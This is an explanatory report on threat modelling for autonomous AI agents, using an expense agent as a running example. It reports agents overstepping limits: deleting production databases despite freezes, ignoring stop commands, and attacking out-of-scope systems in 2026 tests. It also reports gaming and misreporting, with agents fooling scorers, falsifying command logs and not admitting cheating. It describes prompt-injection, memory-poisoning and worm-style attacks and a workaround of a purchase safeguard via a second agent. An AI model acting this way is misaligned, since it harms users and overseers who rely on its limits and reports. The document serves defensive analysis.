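Four of the seven browsers thus created the conditions for bypassing the same-origin policy. The researchers demonstrated data theft only on Atlas, where the outer page and a frame inside it could each steal data from the other. Theft by the frame is more worrying, because a malicious advert could read the page around it. Theft from the frame is harder on today's web, since many sites refuse to load inside another site or do not show private data there.

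The other three agents refused to follow the page's instructions, apparently because of how their developers had trained them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They did not try to write sophisticated injections, so the refusals do not show that the three agents were safe. However, their test made the attack easier than it would be in real life, because the user's request told the agent to do what the page instructed. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack.

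The browsers that gave agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Firefox AI Mode, the least risky browser according to the University of Washington, was also the most limited. Its agent received the text of the outer page only when the user clicked a button to summarise it. Edge was an exception because Copilot could not read frames but could freely read other open tabs. Microsoft, whose Edge browser was among the safer ones, partly funded the research through gifts, but the researchers have published their prompts and test pages so that others can repeat the tests.

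Autonomy is hard to separate from permissions in this study. In Atlas, for example, Agent Mode increased both what the agent could reach and what it could do unprompted. Without Agent Mode, Atlas did not read frames, and it asked for permission to switch modes before typing.

The policy is harder to enforce when an agent works from screenshots. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome missed text that had scrolled out of view in frames from other sites, which suggests that they had access to those frames only through screenshots. As with trust labels, software that receives only the screenshot cannot enforce the policy unless another source identifies which site each region came from.

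A strict version of the policy would also stop some agents from doing their job. The expense agent has to read an amount in the mailbox and enter it on the portal, which is a transfer between origins. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that existing agentic browsers often violated the policy in ordinary use as well as under attack. They built an enforcement mechanism called SOPGuard into an open-source browser, and report that it enforces the policy while preserving the agent's usefulness and slowing it only slightly. For the expense agent, a rule might let amounts pass from the mailbox to the portal and block everything that flows from the portal to other sites.

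### Persistence through memory

Some agents save information between sessions, such as the user's preferences or summaries of earlier conversations. If the expense agent saves a note that reimbursements now go to a new account, deleting the doctored receipt will not remove the note. The agent may use the false account a month later, when nothing hostile is on the screen and the payee appears to come from its own records.

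Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas, Gemini and Comet could combine information from different websites in their chat history. Near the end of the experiments, they asked Comet which animals a fictional user called Alice liked, and it listed animals from earlier conversations and pages. A malicious page could have added a false entry without giving the agent any instruction. The researchers suggest, but did not test, a more serious case in which the agent visits a fake bank page and later gives the user the fraudsters' phone number.

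There is some direct evidence that instructions can also persist. In *Bad Memory*, a July 2026 study listed in UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, Gadgil and colleagues planted malicious text in agents' memory files. The attacks could work in both the current session and later ones, though their effectiveness varied with the system, the model and the attacker's goal.

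An attack's persistence depends mainly on whether the agent has permission to write to a lasting memory and read from it later. A level 1 assistant that remembers old conversations has this weakness, while a level 5 agent that starts afresh with each claim does not. Autonomy matters when the agent saves notes without asking, or acts on them without showing the user where they came from. If a developer uses the trust labels of information-flow control, the software has to save the label with the note. Otherwise the agent could later treat a note taken from an untrusted receipt as trusted.

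Memory also makes the exposure formula less reliable. Once an attack has changed the agent's notes, the probability of another wrong payment may be close to 100% until somebody corrects the notes, no matter how carefully the agent treats new receipts.

### Spread to other people and agents

An agent that can send messages can also pass an attack on. Researchers at Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, demonstrated this with OpenAI's Atlas browser at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, the researchers asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden instructions on the page then made it message all of the user's WhatsApp contacts from the logged-in account, without exploiting any flaw in WhatsApp. The message invited each contact to the same page, so any contact who gave the link to a similar agent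 could spread the attack further.

Such a message keeps spreading if each case causes more than one new case on average. If a user has *k* contacts and a share *q* of them have an agent that falls for the page, each case causes an average of *kq* more. With illustrative values of 200 contacts and *q* = 1.5%, that number is three, and the attack grows. If the agent had to ask before messaging the contacts and users refused 80% of the time, the number would fall to 0.6, and the attack would die out. An imperfect check can therefore contain an attack that spreads, though it would still leave many individual users exposed.

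In another demonstration, Zenity's researchers got Atlas to prepare an order on a logged-in Amazon account, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to do it, and Rufus completed the purchase. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*, the researchers did not hack Rufus, which responded to what looked like a genuine request from the customer. Rufus was thus a second confused deputy. A company that requires approval before its expense agent pays someone should also require approval for payments by any other agent that the expense agent can ask.

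Whether an attack spreads depends on both the agent's permissions and its autonomy. A hijacked agent needs access to contacts or other agents to pass anything on, and the outcome then depends on whether a person has to approve its messages. Zenity's wider results also show that permissions affect the damage. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) reports that an attack on Comet took over an entire computer because the agent could write to local files, a flaw that Perplexity has since fixed. The researchers could not get Gemini in Chrome to interfere with local files, but they did get Copilot in Edge to open a site that ran malware, so the limits that helped Edge in the University of Washington tests did not make it safe.

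OpenAI told reporters that it was researching prompt injection and had strengthened Atlas after Zenity reported the findings in January. According to The Indian Express's *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts* (2026), the company also said the protections extended to browsing in its new ChatGPT app. OpenAI had already planned to discontinue Atlas on 9 August, a few days after the presentation.

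Zenity has a commercial interest in showing that agents need more protection. Press accounts also conflict on which product did best. Gulf News reports that the researchers considered Atlas the best protected, whereas SC Media writes that only Chrome with Gemini did well. The demonstrations are good evidence that these attacks were possible, but the press accounts give no success rates, so they do not show how often an attacker would succeed.

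### Two taxonomies that tie threats to autonomy

Two surveys organise threats by the agent's autonomy. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses five levels adapted from a Google DeepMind scale. A level 1 agent follows fixed rules and keeps no internal state, and a fictional level 5 agent has lasting goals and human values. The levels describe the agent's abilities, so they do not correspond to the user roles of Feng and colleagues. Su and colleagues assign each new ability its own risks.

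| Ability | Main risks | Level at which the risks first emerge |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory | Poisoned memories, drifting values | 3 |
| Planning in several steps | Unstable plans, meeting a goal in unintended ways | 3 |
| Using tools | Misuse of access, irreversible actions | 3 |
| Reflecting on and changing its own strategy | Drifting goals, deception | 4 |
| Communicating with other agents | Collusion, failures that spread | 5 |

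They express the safety problem mathematically as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step *t*, the agent is in a state *s* and takes an action *a*. The aim is to:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ*R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ*C*ᵢ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *d*ᵢ for every harm *i*

*R* is the reward for doing the task, *C*ᵢ measures one kind of harm, *d*ᵢ is the limit on that harm, and γ gives less weight to later steps. For the expense agent, *R* might count completed claims and *C*ᵢ might measure the money paid to wrong accounts. Memory enlarges the set of possible states, and tools enlarge the set of actions. This clearly separates usefulness from safety, but the survey estimates none of these quantities for a real agent. The constraint limits only the average harm, so it would permit a ruinous payment if such payments were rare enough.

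Zhang and colleagues use three tiers. At the cognition tier, an agent reasons, plans and remembers, and an attacker can corrupt its inputs or memory. At the execution tier, the agent uses tools, so confused deputy attacks and damage to files or machinery become possible. At the collective tier, several agents work together and can collude, infect one another or fail one after another as errors spread. In their example of an attack that moves up the tiers, a poisoned memory leads one agent to run a malicious script and then email it to other agents.

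They also rank attacks by what remains afterwards. A bypass affects a single interaction, corruption persists in memory, a breach causes harm outside the model, and a cascade spreads across agents. If the expense agent repeated a false notice in one reply, that would be a bypass, but if it saved the notice as a payee, that would be corruption. The ranking helps with planning recovery, because an employee can correct a bad reply by starting again but has to find and delete a bad memory.

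### Whether each tier brings new kinds of threat

Both surveys go further and claim that greater autonomy changes the nature of threats as well as their size. Su and colleagues support this partly by definition. Memory, planning and tool use are among the features that make an agent level 3 on their scale, so the risks of memory first appear at that level. This result does not carry over to a scale based on the user's role. EchoLeak, for example, exposed confidential data through an assistant with very little autonomy, because the assistant could read the user's email.

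The survey also places risks inconsistently. It states that tool misuse first emerges at level 3, but its risk matrix lists misused tool access at level 2. Different parts of the survey place the exploitation of a badly specified reward at levels 2, 3 and 4. A developer therefore could not safely skip a threat just because the survey places it above the agent's level.

Zhang and colleagues attribute both indirect prompt injection at the cognition tier and confused deputy attacks at the execution tier to a model's failure to separate commands from data. These look more like one weakness with increasingly serious consequences than two kinds of threat. Zhang and colleagues also call the confused deputy a classical problem and compare infections between agents to computer worms. The title of Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) supports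 the same reading. The security firm divides an agentic browser into four trust zones (the chat, the outside servers that run the model, each website and the wider internet) and traces the trouble to data that moves between them without adequate controls, an old problem in web security.

The collective tier has the best claim to posing a new risk. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which one agent reveals flight information and another reveals payment records, which together show where an employee is. Each agent follows its privacy rules, so testing them one at a time would find nothing wrong. People who combine information from separate databases have long posed a similar risk, but defenders now need to test the agents as a group. That need comes from connecting the agents. Even if users approved every message, two agents could leak the same information, because each user would see only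 a harmless part.

Neither survey measured whether threats change with autonomy. The figures that Zhang and colleagues collect come from separate attacks on different systems, including success rates of up to 47.7% for indirect injection against GPT-4o in AgentDojo and up to 90% for planting false answers in a document collection that a model searches. These figures do not show whether the same agent becomes more vulnerable when its user supervises it less. Their summary table also counts OSWorld as evidence on environmental damage, with attack success rate as its measure, although OSWorld tests whether agents can complete ordinary desktop tasks.

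A direct test would vary only how often a person checks the agent's work, keeping the agent, tasks, attacks and permissions the same. A second test would keep the checks fixed and vary the permissions. The Agent Incident Registry cannot replace these tests because it does not record the agents' access to tools. For now, the claim that sparse supervision increases damage rests mainly on reasoning about exposure and delay. The claim that each tier brings new kinds of threat is largely a matter of classification.

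## Harm without an attacker

An expense agent can pay the wrong amount even when nobody is trying to deceive it. It may misread a screen or scene, do more than the user asked, or carry on when it should stop. Defences against prompt injection do little about these failures because there is no hostile instruction to block. As with attacks, sparse supervision makes these failures more damaging because the agent can act on a mistake before anyone sees it.

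### One misread digit

Suppose a hotel emails a faded scan of a bill for €118, and the agent reads the first digit as a 7. The amount becomes €718, an error of €600. The same mistake in the tens column would add only €60. Because the size of an error depends on which digit the model misreads, the share of characters it reads correctly is a poor guide to how much money it will misdirect.

The model makes the same error at every level of autonomy, but the error gets further when the user does less.

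| Level | What happens to the €718 | Who could still correct it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The agent suggests it while the employee fills in the form | The employee, before accepting the suggestion |
| 2, collaborator | The agent enters it in a form they share | The employee, while working on the form |
| 3, consultant | The agent puts it in a finished claim and asks which project to charge | The employee, if the agent also shows the amount |
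| 4, approver | The agent asks for approval to submit it | The employee, by opening the bill |
| 5, observer | The agent submits the claim and the company pays | An accountant, after the payment |

At level 4, a quick look at the form may not catch the error, since €718 is a believable price for a few nights in a hotel. At level 3, an agent that asks only when uncertain may not ask about the amount, because a model can report a wrong reading as confidently as a right one.

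Ordinary software can catch some of these errors. If the bill lists two nights at €54 and breakfast at €10, the items add up to €118, and a program can hold back a claim for €718. A handwritten taxi receipt with a single figure can't be checked this way. Errors may also repeat, since an agent that misreads one hotel's typeface will probably misread that hotel's other bills.

Errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. Suppose the agent overpays five claims by €600 each and underpays five others by the same amount. The underpaid employees will complain and get their money. If the overpaid employees say nothing, the company loses €3,000, even though the average error was zero.

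### Doing too much and failing to stop

A journalist asked Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen with his card for about $31. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) points out that an agent that could only report prices would have returned a list. Operator could turn a request for information into a purchase only because it had the access to pay and was free to do so without asking.

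Their study also includes the case of an alignment director at Meta who watched an agent built on the OpenClaw software start deleting her email. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

An off switch is the essential control at level 5, but even a working one can be too slow. A coding agent in the Cursor editor deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to understand what was happening and use an off switch.

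### The Carnegie Mellon study of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied how failures between people and agents change as agents become more autonomous. They started with 3,754 records from two public repositories, AIAAIC (2,249) and the AI Incident Database (1,505). They searched these for agent products, an "agentic" tag and words in titles, which produced 979 candidates, or 950 after removing duplicates.

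The researchers then checked each candidate against its sources and excluded 255, leaving 695 incidents. Of those excluded, 135 did not involve an agent under their definition, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved a failure that did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

In a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records the search had not selected, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the list of failure modes is more reliable than the counts.

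The researchers sorted the incidents into two bands of autonomy. In the low band (453 incidents), the user takes part in each contribution the agent makes. In the high band (242 incidents), the agent leads while the user delegates, approves or observes. An expense agent that waits for approval of each claim would be in the high band, and so would one that sends only a monthly summary. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.95 for autonomy and 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes.

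The table gives an example of each of the 12 modes in both bands. An incident can belong to several modes, so the counts add up to more than 695.

| Failure mode | Example at low autonomy | Example at high autonomy | Incidents, low / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | Chatbots claim to be licensed therapists | Customers take a support agent's invented policy as official | 63 / 25 |
| Unclear provenance | A chatbot attributes invented articles to a real newspaper | A coding assistant allegedly copies code without naming its source | 184 / 40 |
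| Limited visibility | A smart speaker sends out a private conversation unnoticed | A user cannot see which files an agent is removing | 19 / 19 |
| Insufficient control | A chatbot keeps returning to its own subject | An agent makes changes during a freeze | 45 / 36 |
| Boundary violation | An image tool alters a student's skin colour unasked | An agent buys eggs instead of finding them | 170 / 91 |
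| Failure goes undetected | A consultancy delivers a report with invented references | Faulty login code reaches over 170 apps | 114 / 38 |
| No timely intervention | A phone announces a false sports result | An agent deletes a database in nine seconds | 6 / 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | A chatbot persists with sexual advances after users object | An agent goes on deleting email despite stop commands | 25 / 17 |
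| No effective repair | A false accusation returns after its removal | An agent wipes a drive and bypasses the recycle bin | 22 / 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | A chatbot becomes abusive as users interact with it | A vending agent gradually gives its stock away | 43 / 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | An assistant still returns content since made private | An agent inherits an engineer's access | 16 / 28 |
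| Unhealthy dependency | A teenager becomes attached to a companion chatbot | A driver stops supervising the car | 49 / 5 |

All 12 modes occur in both bands, but in different forms. At low autonomy, the failure is usually a bad output that a person can still question, while at high autonomy it is more often a completed action. Some of these actions harmed people who had never used the agent. For example, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. Other actions destroyed what someone would need to undo them, as when Google's Antigravity agent erased an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache.

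This is only weak evidence against the taxonomies that claim new threats at each tier of autonomy. Wang and colleagues revised their categories until they fitted the incidents, about two thirds of which were low-autonomy, and they acknowledge that a different mix of incidents might have produced different categories. They also left out failures that occur entirely among agents.

Many of the low-autonomy examples are chatbots and voice assistants, while the high band includes coding agents, a self-driving feature and other quite different products, so the bands do not compare one agent under closer and looser supervision. Wang and colleagues conclude that the deployment configuration, more than the model, determines what a user can see, stop and undo. That is a sensible reading of the cases, but the study never changed the configuration while holding the model and task fixed. At least one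 incident also involved an attacker, who tricked a company's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records.

### The Replit and Kiro cases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database despite an explicit freeze on code and actions. He learned of it afterwards. The freeze was an instruction, and the agent still had the permissions needed to delete the database. Wang and colleagues describe such a prohibition as a request that the agent weighs against others.

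In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was using elevated access inherited from an engineer to work on a bug. The access let it bypass Amazon Web Services' usual rule that two people must approve changes to production systems. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, and customers who had never dealt with the agent lost a service in mainland China for about 13 hours.

Both accounts rest on press and repository reports, so some technical details may be missing or wrong. If the reports are accurate, narrower permissions would probably have prevented both failures without closer supervision. Replit's agent could have had read-only access during the freeze, and Kiro could have had its own account with no right to skip the second signature. An employee might tell the expense agent not to submit anything before Friday. That instruction would be no stronger than Replit's freeze, but a portal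 that rejects claims until Friday would block an early submission even if the agent ignored the instruction.

### Incidents without a count of uses

The 695 incidents cannot show that failures become more frequent as autonomy rises. The number of reported incidents in each band depends on three quantities:

reported incidents = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

We know only the ratio of reported incidents, which is 242/453, or about 0.53 high-autonomy incidents for each low-autonomy one. If people used both kinds of agent equally often and the press reported the same share of their failures, high-autonomy agents would fail about half as often per use. If reporting were equal but people used low-autonomy agents ten times as often, high-autonomy agents would fail more than five times as often per use. The share of failures reported probably differs too, since a deleted database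 is more newsworthy than a wrong answer that somebody corrects.

Growth in the number of incidents over time has the same problem. If use tripled while the failure rate halved, incidents would still rise by 50%. The incidents in the study date from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones come from the later years, when agents were more capable and more widely used. Wang and colleagues rightly refuse to draw conclusions about prevalence from their counts.

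Wang and colleagues write that neither repository records how autonomously an agent ran, although Kumar and colleagues note that an optional classification in the AI Incident Database includes a judgement of this. Better records would help with other questions, but they would not supply the missing number of uses, which usually has to come from the companies that run the agents.

Developers can make such comparisons on their own systems. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the number of tasks is known, the result is evidence about a rate. But OpenAI was testing its own products, and it warns that models may behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

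### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

Several agents went well beyond their assigned tasks during security tests in 2026. These incidents are evidence about autonomy, permissions and test design rather than perception, because vision did not cause them.

In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR traces the attack to efforts to fool the test's automated scorer. These efforts often came from agents whose tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their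 assigned scope. The investigators had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The worst behaviour was by an agent that submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

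AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time. The agents did not escape their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they worked. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. But AISI acknowledges it did not specifically forbid social engineering, and that faulty prompts in some runs implied the task was unsolvable within its intended scope. Some agents misbehaved even when they had the correct instructions.

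The 19 actions were also connected, since most came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The rate of 10 in 122 is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would do this elsewhere. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and lack of classifiers.

In July, Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents, in which Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems. According to Anthropic, the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. The tests also ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released models.

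In September, AISI reported on simulated tests that touched no live systems and were again run with the cyber classifiers off. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-scope software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed local systems.

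Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. An agent that asks for permission is therefore not necessarily safer, especially if another program answers. The main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

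OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office tests, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions, such as unauthorised transactions. This is compatible with AISI's result, because a model can behave better on ordinary tasks and worse in a hacking exercise. OpenAI's tests more closely resemble the expense agent's work, but AISI's are more independent. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but the results reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cover hacking ability rather than scope.

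### Security or reliability engineering

Reliability engineers estimate how often a system fails and limit the consequences, whereas security engineers assume that someone is looking for a way around their defences. A misread digit on a receipt is a reliability problem because an engineer can estimate the error rate from a sample of receipts, and adding a check on the total does not cause the model to make errors that evade it.

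Some agents in the 2026 tests did work around obstacles. After someone publicly challenged its malicious code, one of AISI's agents edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents in the OpenAI test found a way to falsify the record of their commands, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. AISI reports that every model it tested for out-of-scope "cheating" attempted it and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked, so asking an agent what it did cannot replace a reliable log.

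These cases support including the agent itself as a source of threat. OpenAI already does something similar, saying that safeguards for models as capable as Astra must cover unauthorised action by the model as well as malicious users. AISI attributes the behaviour to agents pursuing the task they had been set, with no evidence of any wish to cause harm. Security engineers can still plan for what an agent might do with its access without deciding whether it has hostile motives, so including it as a source of threat does not mean treating a badly configured tool as an enemy.

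The cause of an incident still affects how developers can fix it. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including how training and deployment conditions led to them. If a faulty prompt caused the behaviour, the developer can correct it. If training caused it, the same behaviour may appear in every product that uses the model.

An office agent is more likely to receive an impossible task than to attack a software project. Suppose the expense portal requires a receipt that the employee has lost. An agent that keeps trying to finish could create a convincing image of one, even though nobody had attacked it or asked for a forgery. An error rate for reading digits would not cover this. If the portal refused any claim above €300 without a finance officer's approval, it would stop both the misread €718 and a forged receipt for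 the same amount. Telling the agent to ask before claiming more than €300 would work only if the agent followed the instruction.

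## Building a threat model for a given level of autonomy

A €300 limit in the expense portal is the kind of measure that a threat model should produce. To decide whether the limit is necessary and whether €300 is the right amount, a company has to work out what the agent could damage, how that might happen and who would notice. It can do this in seven steps:

1. List the assets and estimate how much harm the loss of each would cause.
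2. Draw the data flows between people, software and outside services.
3. Mark the trust boundaries on the drawing.
4. List the threats at each boundary, including accidents.
5. Estimate how likely each threat is at the planned level of autonomy.
6. Choose limits that make the threats less likely or less harmful.
7. Decide which events will require a new review.

The level of autonomy makes little difference to steps 2 to 4, because a receipt takes the same route to the model whether or not anyone is watching. It matters most in steps 5 and 6. It also affects the estimate of harm when losses grow until somebody notices.

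Six national cyber-security agencies from five countries recommend much the same work in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to model threats before deploying an agent, increase its access and autonomy in stages, and reduce both after failures. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude an expense agent that reads a whole mailbox and makes payments. In August 2026, after several incidents involving AI models, one of the six, the UK's NCSC, issued interim advice recommending sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

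### Assets, data flows and boundaries

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a threat-modelling method for agents, starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. For each asset, the owner rates as low, moderate or high how badly the business would suffer if somebody obtained it without permission (a loss of confidentiality), altered it (integrity) or made it unavailable (availability). High means major disruption or losses and a prolonged or perhaps impossible recovery.

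For the expense agent, the mailbox would probably rate high for confidentiality, because nobody can take back a copied email. The payee details might rate moderate for integrity, since the company can correct them but may not recover the money. The portal would rate low for availability, because a claim can usually wait a day. These ratings help the team focus on the attacks that matter. If an attacker could only make the agent file a restaurant bill under "hotels", the team could safely leave that until last.

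A doctored receipt takes this route through the system:

sender → mailbox → screenshot → model → browser → expense portal → payment

The drawing should include people as well as software. At level 4, the employee comes between the browser and the payment, but not between the mailbox and the model or between the model and other websites. At level 5, the employee isn't on the route and only receives a summary afterwards. A team that draws both versions can see which actions nobody will check.

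### STRIDE at the screenshot boundary

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat whose initials form its name. Engineers apply it to each trust boundary. The table shows it applied to the point where a screenshot enters the model.

| Category | Meaning | Example for the expense agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | Small type on a receipt imitates a notice from the expense system |
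| Tampering | Altering data | The sender edits a bill from €48 to €480 |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | The company kept no screenshots, so it cannot tell whether the employee or the agent changed the payee |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong people | A private message pops up over the form, and the software sends it to the model's provider |
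| Denial of service | Stopping the system from working | A pop-up covers the form until the agent runs out of steps |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining authority one does not have | A stranger's text causes a change that only the employee may make |

One attack can belong in several rows. The imitation notice is spoofing, and it is also elevation of privilege if the agent obeys it. The team needn't argue over where to put it, because the checklist is meant to help people think of threats they would otherwise miss.

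In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made STRIDE more concrete by asking three questions at each boundary: which data the attacker controls, which privileged operation follows, and which component handles the transition. At the screenshot boundary, the attacker controls part of the picture, the operation is a click in the employee's session, and the component is the software that assembles the model's input. Identifying the component shows where a developer could put a defence, such as a filter that covers everything outside the form.

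Zhang and Li's team used the resulting categories to write rules for two programs that search source code for faults. After finishing the rules, they collected 217 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and tested the rules on them. One program found 66.8% of the vulnerabilities with the new rules, compared with 21.7% with its standard rules, and the other found 75.1%, compared with 13.8%. This is good evidence that the categories help engineers find coding faults, at least in OpenClaw, whose earlier faults inspired the rules. In a preliminary audit of live code, the rules also raised many alarms that people had to check by hand. Searching source code also cannot establish whether a model will obey an instruction written in grey text.

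The team left out denial of service, which mostly appears only when a program runs, and repudiation, which concerns logs. A threat model for an office agent should include both. Repudiation is a particular problem when the portal records the agent's clicks under the employee's name. The six agencies recommend that agents be unable to write to the logs and that a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

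STRIDE is also of little help with accidents. When an agent misreads €118 as €718, the company pays too much even though nobody has tampered with anything. The team therefore needs a separate list of what could go wrong without an attacker.

### Attack trees and the OpenClaw case

MATRA uses attack trees to connect the harms in step 1 to the threats in step 4. Each tree has one harmful outcome at the top, such as the theft of customer records. The next level lists all the objectives an attacker must achieve to cause that outcome, and the level below lists alternative ways to achieve each objective.

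For each way, the analyst compares the attacker's skill with the skill required, then considers how well the existing controls would work, and rates the likelihood as low, moderate or high. An attacker will choose the easiest way to achieve each objective but has to achieve all of them, so the likelihood of the outcome is:

likelihood = the minimum, across objectives, of the maximum across ways

The risk score is likelihood × impact, which ranges from 1 to 9 if low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3. The analyst also builds a tree for accidents, in which an unexpected output from the model replaces the attacker's manipulation, and estimates how often that output would occur.

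Van hamme and colleagues applied this to an imaginary developer who runs an online booking service and uses OpenClaw as an assistant. The agent can run commands, query the live customer database, answer support emails and chat with the developer on Telegram. In the main scenario, a customer sends a support email with hidden instructions for the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out.

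| Outcome | Control added | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer steals other customers' records | Sandbox with no network access | 9 | 9 |
| A customer steals other customers' records | List of permitted email recipients, and removal of suspicious links from replies | 9 | 3 |
| A competitor overloads the database | Limits on the time, cost and number of queries | 9 | 3 |
| The agent corrupts bookings by accident | Read-only access to the database | 6 | 3 |

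Only some of the tools ran inside the sandbox, so it did not reduce the first score. The agent could still send email from outside the sandbox. It could also put stolen data into the web address of an image, which Telegram would load automatically. A company could make the same mistake by restricting the expense agent's browser but letting the agent send email.

These scores are Van hamme and colleagues' judgements, not measurements. Nobody attacked the system with and without the controls, and a fall from 9 to 3 does not mean that thefts would become a third as frequent. The score of 6 for accidents looks high. The impact table rates accidental corruption as moderate, but the method gives each outcome the highest impact from any source, in this case an attacker. With a moderate impact, the controls would lower the score from 4 to 2.

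The score also does not account for the work that read-only access prevents. In the accident, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent omits the word "unpaid" from its database command and cancels the paid ones too. Read-only access would prevent this mistake, but the agent could not cancel the unpaid bookings either. Van hamme and colleagues suggest an alternative that still lets the agent do the job, in which the database holds the change until a person confirms it.

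MATRA does not use a scale of autonomy, but a team can add supervision to the tree. At level 4, an attacker who wants a false payment must also get the employee's approval, an objective that disappears at level 5. Under the minimum rule, the need for approval lowers the score only if approval is harder to get than everything else the attacker needs. If the employee approves without reading, the approval objective has a high likelihood and the score stays the same. The team can check the approval log to see which case applies.

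### What the OWASP list, MAESTRO and Microsoft's analysis add

A team that starts from its own drawing can miss threats that others have already encountered. In December 2025, OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation for software security, published a list of the ten most critical risks for agents. The risks are hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, agents that persuade people to approve harmful actions, and rogue agents.

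In announcing the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario link most of the risks to an incident, such as EchoLeak for hijacked goals and the Replit deletion for rogue agents. Misplaced trust, in which polished explanations mislead the person approving an action, has no obvious place in STRIDE. It matters a great deal at level 4 and much less at level 5, where nobody approves individual actions. But a general list cannot rank the risks for a particular company, and several of the ten hardly apply to an expense agent with no memory and no contact with other agents.

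*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to groups of agents. OWASP's work on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. That figure deserves little weight, because generative AI produced the original list of threats, which an expert then reviewed. Nguyen and colleagues also write that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with 65.3% overall.

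MAESTRO, a framework that Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model and its data to the wider ecosystem of agents. The analyst looks for threats within each layer and between layers. The expense team might then examine its monitoring tools or model supplier, which a drawing centred on receipts might omit. But the expense agent has the same layers at level 2 and level 5, so the team still has to record who can stop an action.

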